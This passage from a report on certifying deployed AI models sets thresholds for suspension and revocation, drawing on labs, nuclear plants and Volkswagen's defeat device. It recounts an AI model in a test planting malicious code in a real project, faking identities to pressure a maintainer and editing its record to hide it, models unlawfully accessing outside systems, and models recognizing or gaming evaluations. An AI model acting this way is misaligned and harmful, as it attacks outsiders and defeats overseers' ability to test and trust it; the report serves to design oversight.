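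The strictness of a rule based on shares depends on the number of samples. Suppose a compliant factory has a 1% chance of reaching the higher line in each sample. With three samples in six months, one such result is enough to fail, so the factory has a 3% chance of failing. With six samples, it takes two, and the chance falls to 0.15%. With twelve, it takes four, and the chance is about one in 200,000. A certifier that adopts such a rule should therefore fix the number of tests as well as the share.

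### False alarms from counting months

If each month is independent and a compliant source exceeds the line with probability *p*, the chance of at least *k* exceedances in *n* months is

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* months from *n*. For two of six with *p* at 1%, this comes to 1 − 0.99⁶ − 6 × 0.01 × 0.99⁵, or 0.0015. For four of six with *p* at 10%, it is 0.0013. The two rules thus give similar protection to a source that goes slightly over its limit one month in ten and far over one month in a hundred.

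These figures cover a single six-month window, but regulators use overlapping ones. EPA's *Significant Noncompliance* (1997) tells sewer authorities to check the two numerical criteria after every quarter, over a rolling six months. High months in June and July fall into different halves of the year, but a rolling window can include both. Checking every month puts more such pairs in the same window.

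Correlation between months raises the chances much more. The last row of the table shows the chances if half of all exceedances are followed by another the next month and the long-run share of high months stays the same.

| Chance that a compliant source triggers the rule | Two of six (1% of months over the higher line) | Four of six (10% of months over the limit) |
|---|---|---|
| One six-month window, independent months | 0.15% | 0.13% |
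| First year, rolling window checked monthly | 0.43% | 0.55% |
| One six-month window, correlated months | 1.5% | 3.0% |

An AI model's results could easily be correlated in this way, for example if a stricter version of the grader stays in use for several months. The certifier should estimate the correlation from its own records before relying on the figures that assume independent months.

These rules fit the running example if the certifier groups its tests into four-week periods of 8,000 prompts. The higher line, 40% over the limit, is then 112 harmful answers per period. A model exactly at the limit would reach it in about 0.04% of periods, so it would almost never do so twice in six periods. A model with a harmful-answer rate of 1.5% would reach it in 78% of periods and would trigger the two-of-six rule after about ten weeks on average.

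The four-of-six rule would be much too strict if "any amount" meant more than 80 harmful answers. A model exactly at the limit would exceed 80 in 47% of periods, and in at least four of six periods about 29% of the time. The table assumes a 10% chance of exceeding 80 in a period, which corresponds to a model with a harmful-answer rate of about 0.87%. If the certificate permits a 1% rate, the certifier should set the persistence threshold at 92 harmful answers, which a model at the limit reaches in 10% of periods. The rule would then catch a model with a 1.2% rate within the first six periods about 69% of the time.

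Neither rule would catch the week at 5%. That week's 100 harmful answers, together with 36 from three ordinary weeks, would bring one period's total above 112, but the rule requires two such periods. The certifier can add a trigger for any week with 45 or more harmful answers. A model at the limit would set it off about once in a million weeks, while a model at 3% would set it off in the first week about 98% of the time.

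Counting high periods is an inefficient way to detect a breach. The betting test with weekly starts and a shared stake, described earlier, detects a model at 1.5% in about five weeks instead of ten, because it also uses the size of each count. With counting, however, a provider can check the result by hand and has time to fix the problem after one bad period before it faces a sanction. The tally of high periods has to carry over to new versions of the model, or a provider could reset it at will.

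### Behavior too rare to sample

For the gravest failures, the weekly test will normally find nothing, and the certifier needs to know how much that is worth. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is the 95% upper bound. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

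| Clean test prompts | 95% upper bound | Failures a week that this allows, in 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one week) | 0.15% | 15,000 |
| 104,000 (one year) | 0.003% | 288 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

At 2,000 prompts a week, running the number of prompts in the last row would take almost 290 years. The bound also assumes that the certifier recognizes every failure. If its grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

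The certifier can instead search the records of actual use for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much searching this can require. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. That search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

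Four incidents in 481 million transcripts isn't a failure rate, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. The count also includes only the incidents that the search found. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of them, because the model's reasoning presented its actions as justified.

### The July 2026 incident

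AISI's testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 shows what a certifier can learn from a single severe event. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of cybersecurity challenges with seven models, 43 of them with Mythos 5. The models had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Across all the runs, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

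AISI explains that the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviors, mostly from one agent, so they are not 19 independent failures. The run is a better unit for a failure rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval from about 10 to 36%. The runs were not fully independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

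The attack with fake identities happened in one run of 43, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 12%. The conditions were also unusual. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some of the instructions wrongly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution, and that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with this error. But AISI found that the model sometimes took unsanctioned actions even when its instructions were correct. The institute concluded in August that the behavior was "possible, sustained, and new", and that it couldn't yet tell how likely the behavior was elsewhere.

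*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident by editing the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and letting the model continue with simulated tools. The edits included up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the edits also included a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. Asked directly, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person, yet it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. The replays show that the original attack did not result from a simple misunderstanding about who was real.

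Järviniemi and colleagues then wrote 100 new scenarios, each starting after several failed attempts at a challenge, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 9% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
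| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0 | 0.6% |

The upper bounds assume that every run is independent, which is generous because each scenario is repeated three or five times. If the repetitions always gave the same result, a score with no failures would represent only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 3%. The rates also don't describe ordinary use, because all the scenarios resemble the one that went wrong.

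A clean result can also mean that a model recognized the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, and Anthropic's later models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the later models' improvement, while AISI can't rule out that these models behaved well because they noticed the evaluation. GPT-5.5's zero is doubtful for a different reason, which is that the model mostly cited practical obstacles when it held back, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

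### Revoking after one event

A single event can be enough evidence to revoke a certificate if the permitted rate is low enough, despite the usual objection that one event proves nothing about a rate. Suppose the certificate permits such an attack in at most one run in a million. A compliant model would then have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of producing even one in 43 runs, so a single attack is stronger evidence of a breach than any of the weekly cut-offs require. More generally, one event is enough at error level α if the number of trials multiplied by the limit is less than α.

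In public use, by contrast, high volume makes even rare failures likely. A model that failed gravely once in 100 million requests would do so about every ten weeks at 10 million requests a week, and would have a 99% chance of at least one grave failure in a year. A rule that revoked certification after a single grave failure would eventually remove every popular model, including very good ones, while a worse model with few users might keep its certificate for years.

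Such a rule would also penalize looking for incidents. Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluation organization. It then searched hundreds of millions more transcripts and published the results. A provider that expected to lose its certificate over what it found would have good reason to search less carefully.

But waiting for a second event means accepting the harm twice, which is unacceptable for some harms. Under the cost rule used earlier, the certifier revokes when the odds of a breach exceed the cost of a false revocation divided by the cost of a miss. If a miss is 1,000 times as costly as a false revocation, a breach probability of about 0.1% is enough to revoke. If a model is confirmed to have helped once with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, revoking its certification is reasonable even if the model is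 probably within its limit.

For most grave events, including attacks like the one in July, the certifier can do better by restricting the product at once, for instance by requiring the provider to cut off the model's unsupervised internet access, and then replaying the event. Ten replays would probably have shown whether Mythos 5 repeats its attack, because a model that attacks in 60% of runs has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking in none of ten. The certifier would revoke the certificate if the model repeated the behavior under the conditions the certificate covers. AISI's results alone wouldn't show that a certified product had breached its terms, because AISI had switched off safeguards that the public versions use.

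The trigger should depend on what the model attempted, not on whether it succeeded. The July attack failed because a person noticed it, and AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow. The water rule's "could cause" wording covers such cases well. A certificate should list the qualifying events just as concretely, for example an attack on a system outside the assigned task or an attempt to deceive a person into running malicious code.

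Clean replays alone shouldn't restore the product to full use. Three hundred clean replays would still be consistent with the behavior occurring 1% of the time, and the model might have recognized the test. The certifier should also ask the provider to identify what caused the behavior and show that this cause has changed.

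## Suspension, revocation and reinstatement

When a test indicates a problem, most regulators work through a series of steps before revoking a certificate. They require stronger evidence for the later steps, which do more damage if they are mistaken.

### From a signal to a lost certificate

The table sets out such a series for the running example, with its 1% limit and 2,000 prompts a week. The numbers are illustrative.

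| Step | What the certifier needs first | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory retest | A signal from a control chart or change test | The certifier sends 8,000 fresh prompts within days |
| Notice | At least 98 harmful answers in the retest | The provider sees the result and can reply |
| Repair period | The same result and a credible repair plan | The provider fixes the problem by a deadline |
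| Restricted use | A breach confined to one feature or kind of request | The provider switches off that part |
| Rollback | Evidence that the last certified version still passes | The provider restores that version |
| Suspension | A breach that outlasts the deadline, or an emergency | The provider loses the certificate temporarily |
| Revocation | A failed repair and a lifetime betting test past 1,000, or proof of deceit | The provider has to apply again from the start |
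| Appeal | The provider's evidence of an error | An independent reviewer decides |

The retest has to use fresh prompts and start a new count, because the high result that prompted it was probably partly luck. A model exactly at the limit would give 98 or more harmful answers in 8,000 about 3% of the time, and a model that gives harmful answers at a rate of 1.5% would do so about 98% of the time. A 3% risk of error is acceptable for a notice but much too high for revocation, so revocation also requires the betting test.

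*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes a similar series of steps for robots. A single bad reading goes into "quarantine" and has no effect until a second reading confirms it or the certifier rules out a measurement error. Without this rule, they argue, faulty sensors would gradually strip any long-serving robot of its permissions. A confirmed decline across several of the robot's systems first restricts what the robot may do, then leads to a full re-evaluation, then to suspension, and to revocation only if the robot needs retraining or new hardware. Eide and Holt have not tested the scheme and give no thresholds.

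They also treat a changed environment differently from a changed robot. If the surroundings no longer resemble those in which the robot earned its certificate, it needs recertification rather than a sanction. This is fair to a provider whose behavior rate rises only because its users have changed. But the harm to the public is the same whatever the cause, so the certifier should still restrict the product during recertification, but not count the episode against the provider.

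### Clinical laboratories

The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has used steps like these for decades to oversee laboratories that test patients' blood and other samples. Laboratories must take part in *proficiency testing*, in which an outside program sends them samples and grades their results. According to eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the pass mark for most kinds of testing is 80%. A laboratory that fails two testing events in a row, or two out of three, has failed to participate successfully and faces sanctions.

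GAO's *Clinical Lab Quality*, a report by Congress's auditors, describes the usual schedule as five samples three times a year, so a laboratory fails an event if it gets two of the five wrong. A good laboratory that gets 5% of samples wrong would almost never fail two of three events (about 0.15% of the time). One that gets 20% wrong would do so about 17% of the time, so it can take years to identify a bad laboratory this way.

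After a first failure, CMS may order training or technical help instead of a sanction. It cannot do this if patients are in immediate jeopardy, or if the laboratory offers no evidence that it has fixed the problem or has a poor record. New York's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center, similarly sends either a two-week notification or an order to stop testing, depending on past performance, the danger to patients and the root cause of the failure.

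Before imposing a sanction, CMS has to explain its reasons and allow at least 10 days for a reply. It then gives at least 15 days' notice before the sanction takes effect, or 5 days if there is immediate jeopardy. It can fine the laboratory, monitor it on site or direct how it fixes its problems. It can also limit the certificate to the kinds of testing the laboratory still does well. A laboratory can appeal to an administrative law judge, and CMS normally has to wait for the judge's decision before it suspends, limits or revokes a certificate.

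In practice, CMS rarely reached the later steps. GAO found that CMS sanctioned 501 laboratories from 1998 through 2004, fewer than 3% of those that state agencies inspected. CMS proposed sanctions against more than 9,000 over the same period, although that count may include some laboratories more than once. Most fixed their problems during a grace period of 23 days for immediate jeopardy or 90 days for other serious deficiencies.

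This could mean that the threat worked, but inspectors found the same serious deficiency at consecutive inspections in 274 laboratories, and CMS sanctioned only 30 of them. A laboratory could apparently repair a deficiency, relapse and repair it again with little risk of sanction. GAO concluded that it was unclear how well the process motivated laboratories to comply consistently. A certifier can prevent this cycle by keeping a record of past breaches and shortening the repair period after each one.

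### How long to allow for repairs

A fixed 90-day repair period would suit AI models badly, because the harm done in that time depends on how far a model exceeds its limit. With the 10 million harmful requests a week assumed earlier, a model that gives harmful answers to 1.5% of them would exceed its limit by about 640,000 answers in 90 days, and a model that does so for 5% would exceed it by more than 5 million.

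The certifier can instead decide how many excess harmful answers it will accept during a repair, *H*, and calculate the deadline from that:

time allowed = *H* / (*N* × (*p* − *L*))

Here *N* is the number of harmful requests a week, *p* is the model's estimated rate and *L* is the limit. If *H* is 100,000, a provider whose model is at 1.1% has ten weeks, one at 1.5% has two weeks, and one at 5% has about 42 hours. At the same rate, popular products get less time than obscure ones because the public's exposure is greater, though their providers will object.

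A provider can seldom retrain a model in 42 hours, but it may be able to restore an old one. OpenAI took about 24 hours to bring back the earlier GPT-4o after the sycophantic update. The certifier can check whether a rollback would help by sending the same 8,000 fresh prompts to the current version and the last certified one. If the current version gives 120 harmful answers and the old one gives 48, the provider should restore the old version. If both give 120, attackers have probably found a new trick that works on both, and a rollback would only remove any security patches added since.

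For this to work, the provider has to keep more than the old weights. Anthropic's server bugs of 2025 arose in the software and routing around its models, so restoring earlier weights would not have fixed them. A certificate should require the provider to keep a complete, working copy of the certified system, including its instructions, filters and serving software, and to show once or twice a year that it can switch to that copy.

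### Acting before the hearing

Some breaches are too dangerous to allow time for notice and repair. CMS may suspend or limit a laboratory's certificate before the hearing if there is immediate jeopardy or if the laboratory refuses to provide information or admit inspectors. Even then, CMS cannot revoke the certificate until after the hearing. Eide and Holt likewise let a few events, such as a collision or a breach of a force limit, bypass all their scores.

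For an AI model, the emergency triggers would be the grave single events described earlier, a rate many times the limit, and a provider that blocks or deceives the certifier. Five days' notice is too long here. A model with a 5% rate would give about 290,000 excess harmful answers in that time. The certifier could suspend certification immediately, as long as the suspension lapses after, say, 14 days unless a retest or an independent reviewer upholds it.

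In 2011, the makers of web browsers faced an emergency of this kind. DigiNotar was a Dutch *certificate authority*, a company that issues the digital certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. An intruder broke into its systems and issued more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one of them, for Google's sites, to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not tell the browser makers. They learned of the false Google certificate in late August, after a user in Iran reported a warning, and within days began removing DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities. The company was bankrupt by the end of September.

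The browser makers were right to stop trusting DigiNotar without first estimating a failure rate, because a certificate authority's job is to vouch for others and DigiNotar could not say which of its certificates were false. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar had issued for the Dutch government, whose online services depended on them. It withdrew the exemption a few days later, when an investigation showed that nobody could vouch for those certificates either.

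California's Department of Motor Vehicles acted just as abruptly against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, effective immediately. It judged the cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting their safety. The department said Cruise had not initially disclosed the dragging, but Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full video.

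The department let Cruise keep its permit to test with a safety driver. This is a good example of restricted use, because the company could keep working on the fault without exposing the public to driverless cars. The department set no end date for the suspension and told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

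Concealment made both cases worse. A regulator can give a provider time to repair a fault only if it can believe the provider's reports about it. A certifier could therefore reasonably treat a hidden breach as an emergency, even if it would have allowed weeks to repair the same breach had the provider disclosed it.

The browser makers gave Entrust, another certificate authority, much more time. In June 2024 Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust. It cited several years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve, rather than a single disaster like DigiNotar's. Chrome would keep accepting certificates issued before a date in the autumn, so customers had about four months to choose a new supplier and could use their existing certificates until they expired. Mozilla set a similar date. In 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business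 to a competitor.

The slower schedule suited a persistent problem, since a few more months added little to years of failures. Only part of this approach applies to AI, because a model that has drifted out of its limits harms existing customers as much as new ones, whereas an Entrust certificate issued before the cut-off date was probably sound.

### The bar for return

Suppose the certifier suspends a model when it gives more than 80 harmful answers in 8,000 and reinstates it at 80 or fewer. A model whose true rate of harmful answers is exactly at the 1% limit would exceed 80 nearly half the time, so its certificate would change status about six times a year even though its behavior stayed the same.

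The remedy is to leave a gap between the suspension and reinstatement cut-offs. Engineers call this *hysteresis*. A thermostat, for example, might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The certifier could suspend a certificate at 98 harmful answers, enough for it to prove a breach, and reinstate it at 62 or fewer, few enough for the provider to prove compliance. A model exactly at the limit would then lose its certificate by chance only about once in three years.

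One good result is weak evidence if the provider can keep trying. A model at the limit has about a 2% chance of passing in any one period, but about a 25% chance of passing at least once in a year. If it has to pass two periods in a row, its chance of doing so within a year falls to about 0.6%. A provider that has brought its model's true rate back to 0.6% would pass twice in a row about 96% of the time, so the second test would usually delay reinstatement by little more than four weeks.

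A model at 0.9% is within its limit, but under the stricter bar it would pass two periods in a row less than 2% of the time. If the certifier suspended it by mistake, it could stay suspended for years. The provider should therefore be able to pay for a test as large as the one used at renewal, which such a model would usually pass.

Under CMS's rules, a laboratory that has lost its certificate for some kind of testing must pass two consecutive proficiency testing events to regain it, and the suspension or limitation lasts at least six months. CMS seems more lenient in practice. Its *CLIA Annual Laboratory Registry Overview* lists at least 15 laboratories whose certificates it limited in 2025 for unsuccessful proficiency testing and then reinstated. The recorded date of compliance was within seven weeks of the limitation for 11 of them, and on the same day for two. The registry doesn't include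 a reason for these short gaps or a separate date for each reinstatement, so some laboratories may have waited longer. A certifier that publishes a strict rule for reinstatement should also publish how it applied the rule in each case.

### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most carefully designed conditions for return. It assigns a color to each inspection finding and to each performance indicator that a plant reports every quarter. Green means very low safety significance, White low, Yellow moderate and Red high. Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the colors determine which of the five columns of an *action matrix* the plant falls in.

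| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the operator identified itself | Ordinary inspections |
| 2 | Other White results | Reviews the operator's analysis of the causes |
| 3 | One Yellow result | Also checks how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Several Yellow results or one Red | Inspects broadly, sets written conditions, and may order a shutdown |
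| 5 | The NRC loses confidence that the operator can or will run the plant safely | Orders a shutdown |

A plant must pass an inspection before it moves back, even if its numbers have improved. If an indicator goes from White to Green before the NRC has inspected the causes, the agency opens a substitute White finding, which keeps the plant in its column. In the running example, the equivalent would be a model whose count fell from 110 to 75 with no explanation. The fall might be luck, or it might come from an unlogged change that the provider could reverse next month, so the certifier should keep the breach open until the provider has identified the cause.

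Column 4 is harder to leave. The NRC lists what the operator must do, in terms "as clear and objective as possible", and the plant stays in Column 4 until inspectors confirm that everything has been done, even if no findings remain open. According to the agency's manual, real improvement usually takes longer than several quarters. Arkansas Nuclear One, for example, was in Column 4 from 2015 to 2018. For up to two years after a plant leaves, the NRC may add up to 200 hours of inspection.

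The most severe sanction has no numerical trigger. The manual gives examples of unacceptable performance, such as repeated serious violations or a pattern of failing to fix known problems, and leaves the decision to the agency's judgment. A certifier could likewise use fixed numerical triggers for retests, notices and suspensions, and leave revocation to a reasoned human decision.

NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memorandum of January 26, records two changes that loosen the matrix. First, several White results no longer add up to Column 3. This removes a persistence trigger, so a plant can now accumulate small failures without moving beyond Column 2. Second, White findings that an operator identifies itself no longer count toward a column, although inspectors still follow them up. The second change is worth copying in a certification scheme, because it gives providers a reason to look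 for faults.

On March 25 the Commission also voted to scale back its inspection program. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the total cut in baseline inspection hours at 38%, including changes made in 2025 and others still proposed. The agency cites long-term evidence that plants have performed better since the oversight process began in 2000. Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 also required the agency to revise the process "to reduce unnecessary burdens", according to an NRC staff paper.

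The Commission also approved new criteria for deciding which problems are more than minor. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) that there will be fewer documented findings of very low significance. This may well save effort on trivial matters, but if findings fell in proportion to inspection hours, an unchanged plant would appear 38% better. Counts from before and after the reform are therefore not comparable. A certifier that cut its weekly prompts or relaxed its grader would have to set a new baseline for the same reason.

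### The position for AI

The European Union's AI Act already contains several of these steps. Article 44 applies to *notified bodies*, the organizations that EU countries authorize to assess high-risk systems. If a notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the Act's requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline it sets. The body must give reasons, and the provider can appeal. The article does not specify a failure rate, the length of the deadline or the conditions for reinstating a certificate, so each notified body will have to decide these.

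The article also won't apply to many high-risk systems. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, providers can assess their own systems and so never hold a certificate. The duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. General-purpose models fall under separate rules, which let the European Commission order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

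The United States has no such certificate, but on June 12, 2026, its Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result of this and other government actions as a licensing system in practice.

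This shows that a government can remove a hosted model quickly and that the provider can restore it within three weeks. But it is a poor precedent for a behavioral certificate. Export controls regulate who may receive a technology, not how often it misbehaves, and neither model held a certificate with a limit to breach. Without such a limit, a provider can't tell in advance what would get its model withdrawn or what evidence would get it reinstated.

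### Users who depend on the model

Withdrawing a model harms customers who have built products on it. A hospital may have to return to slower methods, and a software company may have to test a replacement in a few days. Saparning's design for a revocable certificate would deliberately add to these losses by having insurers cover only deployments with an active certificate. A hospital could then lose its liability coverage because of a provider's mistake. This gives customers a strong reason to choose certified models, but it also makes a false revocation more harmful, so under the cost rule described earlier, the certifier needs stronger evidence before it acts. A sensible compromise would be to continue coverage during a suspension and end it only at revocation.

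An abrupt stop can itself be dangerous. Eide and Holt give the example of a robot that loses its authorization while moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. Their protocol has the robot slow down, bring the patient to a supported position, and hand over to a qualified person before it stops. An AI agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database needs similar treatment. The certifier could bar new tasks at once and give existing ones a few hours to reach a safe stopping point.

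Suspension can increase the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose the certifier suspends a model that gives harmful answers to 1.5% of harmful requests, and its users divide between a certified model with a rate of 0.6% and an uncertified one with a rate of 5%. If more than about one in five harmful requests goes to the uncertified model, the total number of harmful answers rises. That share could easily be higher, because people who want harmful answers will look for the weakest model. This is a reason to prefer a rollback or a restriction whenever either would fix the problem, since both keep users on a certified product.

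Costs like these make certifiers reluctant to act. Mozilla hesitated over DigiNotar's government certificates because a country's services relied on them, and a certifier would feel the same pressure over a model with hundreds of millions of users. Smaller sanctions are easier to impose. GAO reports that from 2002 through 2004, COLA, a private laboratory accreditor, made about 30 laboratories a year stop all testing, but made about 217 a year stop particular tests after they failed proficiency testing.

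The certifier can also make leniency harder to hide. NRC staff who want to depart from the action matrix need approval from the agency's top manager, who then has to inform the Commission. A certifier could publish every case in which its rules called for a suspension but it did not impose one.

Customers can reduce the harm from a suspension by preparing for it. The certifier could require each provider to keep a list of business customers and warn them as soon as a retest confirms a breach. Similarly, CMS can demand a sanctioned laboratory's client list within 10 days and write to the clients about the problem. Customers in critical fields could also keep a second certified model ready and test it before they need it.

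### Models that people have downloaded

None of these steps works properly for a model whose weights are public. Once people have downloaded the weights, the provider can't patch their copies, roll them back or switch them off. Revocation can still lead hosting companies to drop the model and can serve as notice to businesses to stop relying on it, but anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can go on using it.

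An exact copy of the weights won't drift, so a certificate could identify the file by its digital fingerprint and remain accurate for that file. But users can change their copies, and even remove the safety training, as Richter and colleagues did. The original certificate wouldn't describe the modified model. It makes more sense to certify a particular company's service, including its weights, filters and instructions, because the company can repair or withdraw that service.

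If a certifier does certify the weights themselves, it should demand more evidence at the start, because it can't correct a mistake later. Suppose a hosted model in breach stays in use for five weeks before the certifier stops it, while an open model in breach stays in use for two years. With the same number of users, wrongly certifying the open model does about 20 times as much harm. If wrongly refusing a certificate does as much harm as a five-week breach, the certifier should refuse the hosted model when the probability of a breach is above 50%, and the open one when it is above about 5%.

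## How providers can game the thresholds

A provider can keep its certificate by running a model that stays within the limit, or by making a worse model appear to. Cheating may be cheaper, since filters cost money to run and users dislike refusals. Car makers have faced the same choice over emissions limits for decades, and Volkswagen's emissions software is the best-documented case of cheating.

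### How Volkswagen's cars recognized a test

Regulators measure a car's emissions on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published speed profile. The US city test lasts about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, points out that publishing these conditions lets an independent laboratory run the test fairly, but also shows manufacturers exactly what a test looks like.

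The team reconstructed Volkswagen's method from the software in the cars' engine computers, which Bosch made.

1. When the engine started, the software assumed that a test had begun, as long as temperatures and air pressure were within very wide ranges.
2. As the car moved, the software compared the distance covered with the time elapsed. Later versions held seven pairs of curves, which closely matched the distances a car would cover during known tests.
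3. Once the car had strayed outside all seven, the software ruled out a test and switched to its settings for ordinary driving.

With those settings, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software assumed by default that the car was being tested. This was the safe choice because missing a real test could have exposed the company, while a false alarm only made the car run clean for a few more minutes. An AI provider could also treat doubtful requests as tests. If its detector caught 99% of the certifier's prompts and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary requests, the provider would pay for proper safeguards on only about a twentieth of its traffic.

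Much cruder ways of detecting a test also work. Contag and colleagues found that the Fiat 500X cleaned its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, which is longer than the European laboratory test of about 20 minutes. In the early 1990s, General Motors sold Cadillacs that polluted more when the air conditioning was on, which it never was during tests. The company paid an $11 million fine.

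No laboratory test under the published conditions could have exposed Volkswagen's software. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, regulators uncovered it after researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), measured emissions on the road in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars that December, with little effect. It admitted using the software in September 2015, after regulators refused to certify its diesels for the next model year without a proper explanation. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 US vehicles were affected.

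Europe responded by adding road tests in 2017. Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, so the rules state an allowance separately from the limit. For nitrogen oxides, new diesel models could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometer, partly to give manufacturers time to adapt. The multiple then fell to 1.5, which allowed only for measurement error, and later to 1.1 as instruments improved. A certifier should likewise state its limit and its allowance for error separately, so that it can reduce the allowance when it tests more without appearing to change the standard.

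### Treating the certifier's requests differently

The weekly count includes only the answers the certifier receives. A provider that recognizes the certifier's account, IP address or prompt style can send the certifier's requests to a safer model.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a similar case on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare models' answers. In April 2025, Meta submitted a model labeled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental", which briefly ranked second. The Llama-4 Maverick that Meta released to the public was a different model. LMArena concluded that Meta had not interpreted its policy the way LMArena expected, and revised the policy. Because Meta labeled the model experimental, this is a weaker case of concealment than Volkswagen's.

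Ferrara defines a defeat device in an AI system by three elements: a feature that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, a concealed change in behavior that depends on that feature, and a better test result. A filter that openly refuses a suspicious request doesn't qualify. The definition doesn't require intent, because a model may learn to recognize tests without anyone planning it. Ferrara cites research in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished evaluations from ordinary conversations with an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. Of 30 published cases Ferrara classifies, 19 arose from training rather than deliberate design. Ferrara chose the cases to illustrate a range of types, so they don't show how common either origin is.

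Ferrara proposes finding such devices by changing one feature of a test at a time, such as the prompt's format, the user's apparent identity or the signs of monitoring, and seeing which changes affect the model's behavior. Nobody has yet validated the method, and it would miss a trigger the tester hadn't thought of.

A certifier can detect a model that behaves better under testing without knowing what triggers the change. It sends similar sets of prompts through its declared account and through ordinary customer accounts. Suppose 2,000 prompts produce 12 harmful answers on the declared account and 30 on the ordinary ones. If both reached the same system, the ordinary accounts would do at least this much worse only about 0.4% of the time. If the same rates continued for four weeks, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. The certifier should use the ordinary accounts for its official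 count and treat a confirmed gap as a breach, whether the provider or the model caused it, considering intent only when it sets the sanction.

Thousands of harmful requests from one customer would stand out, and many providers would close the account. The certifier could instead spread its 2,000 prompts over 200 accounts, sending ten from each along with 90 harmless ones, though this takes ten times as many requests. The certificate also has to authorize this in advance, since it would otherwise break most providers' terms of service.

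*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) offers a cryptographic alternative. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate questions. The provider answers all of them and commits to its answers, so it can't change them later. The auditor then retrieves a random subset through *private information retrieval*, which prevents the provider from learning which answers the auditor looked up.

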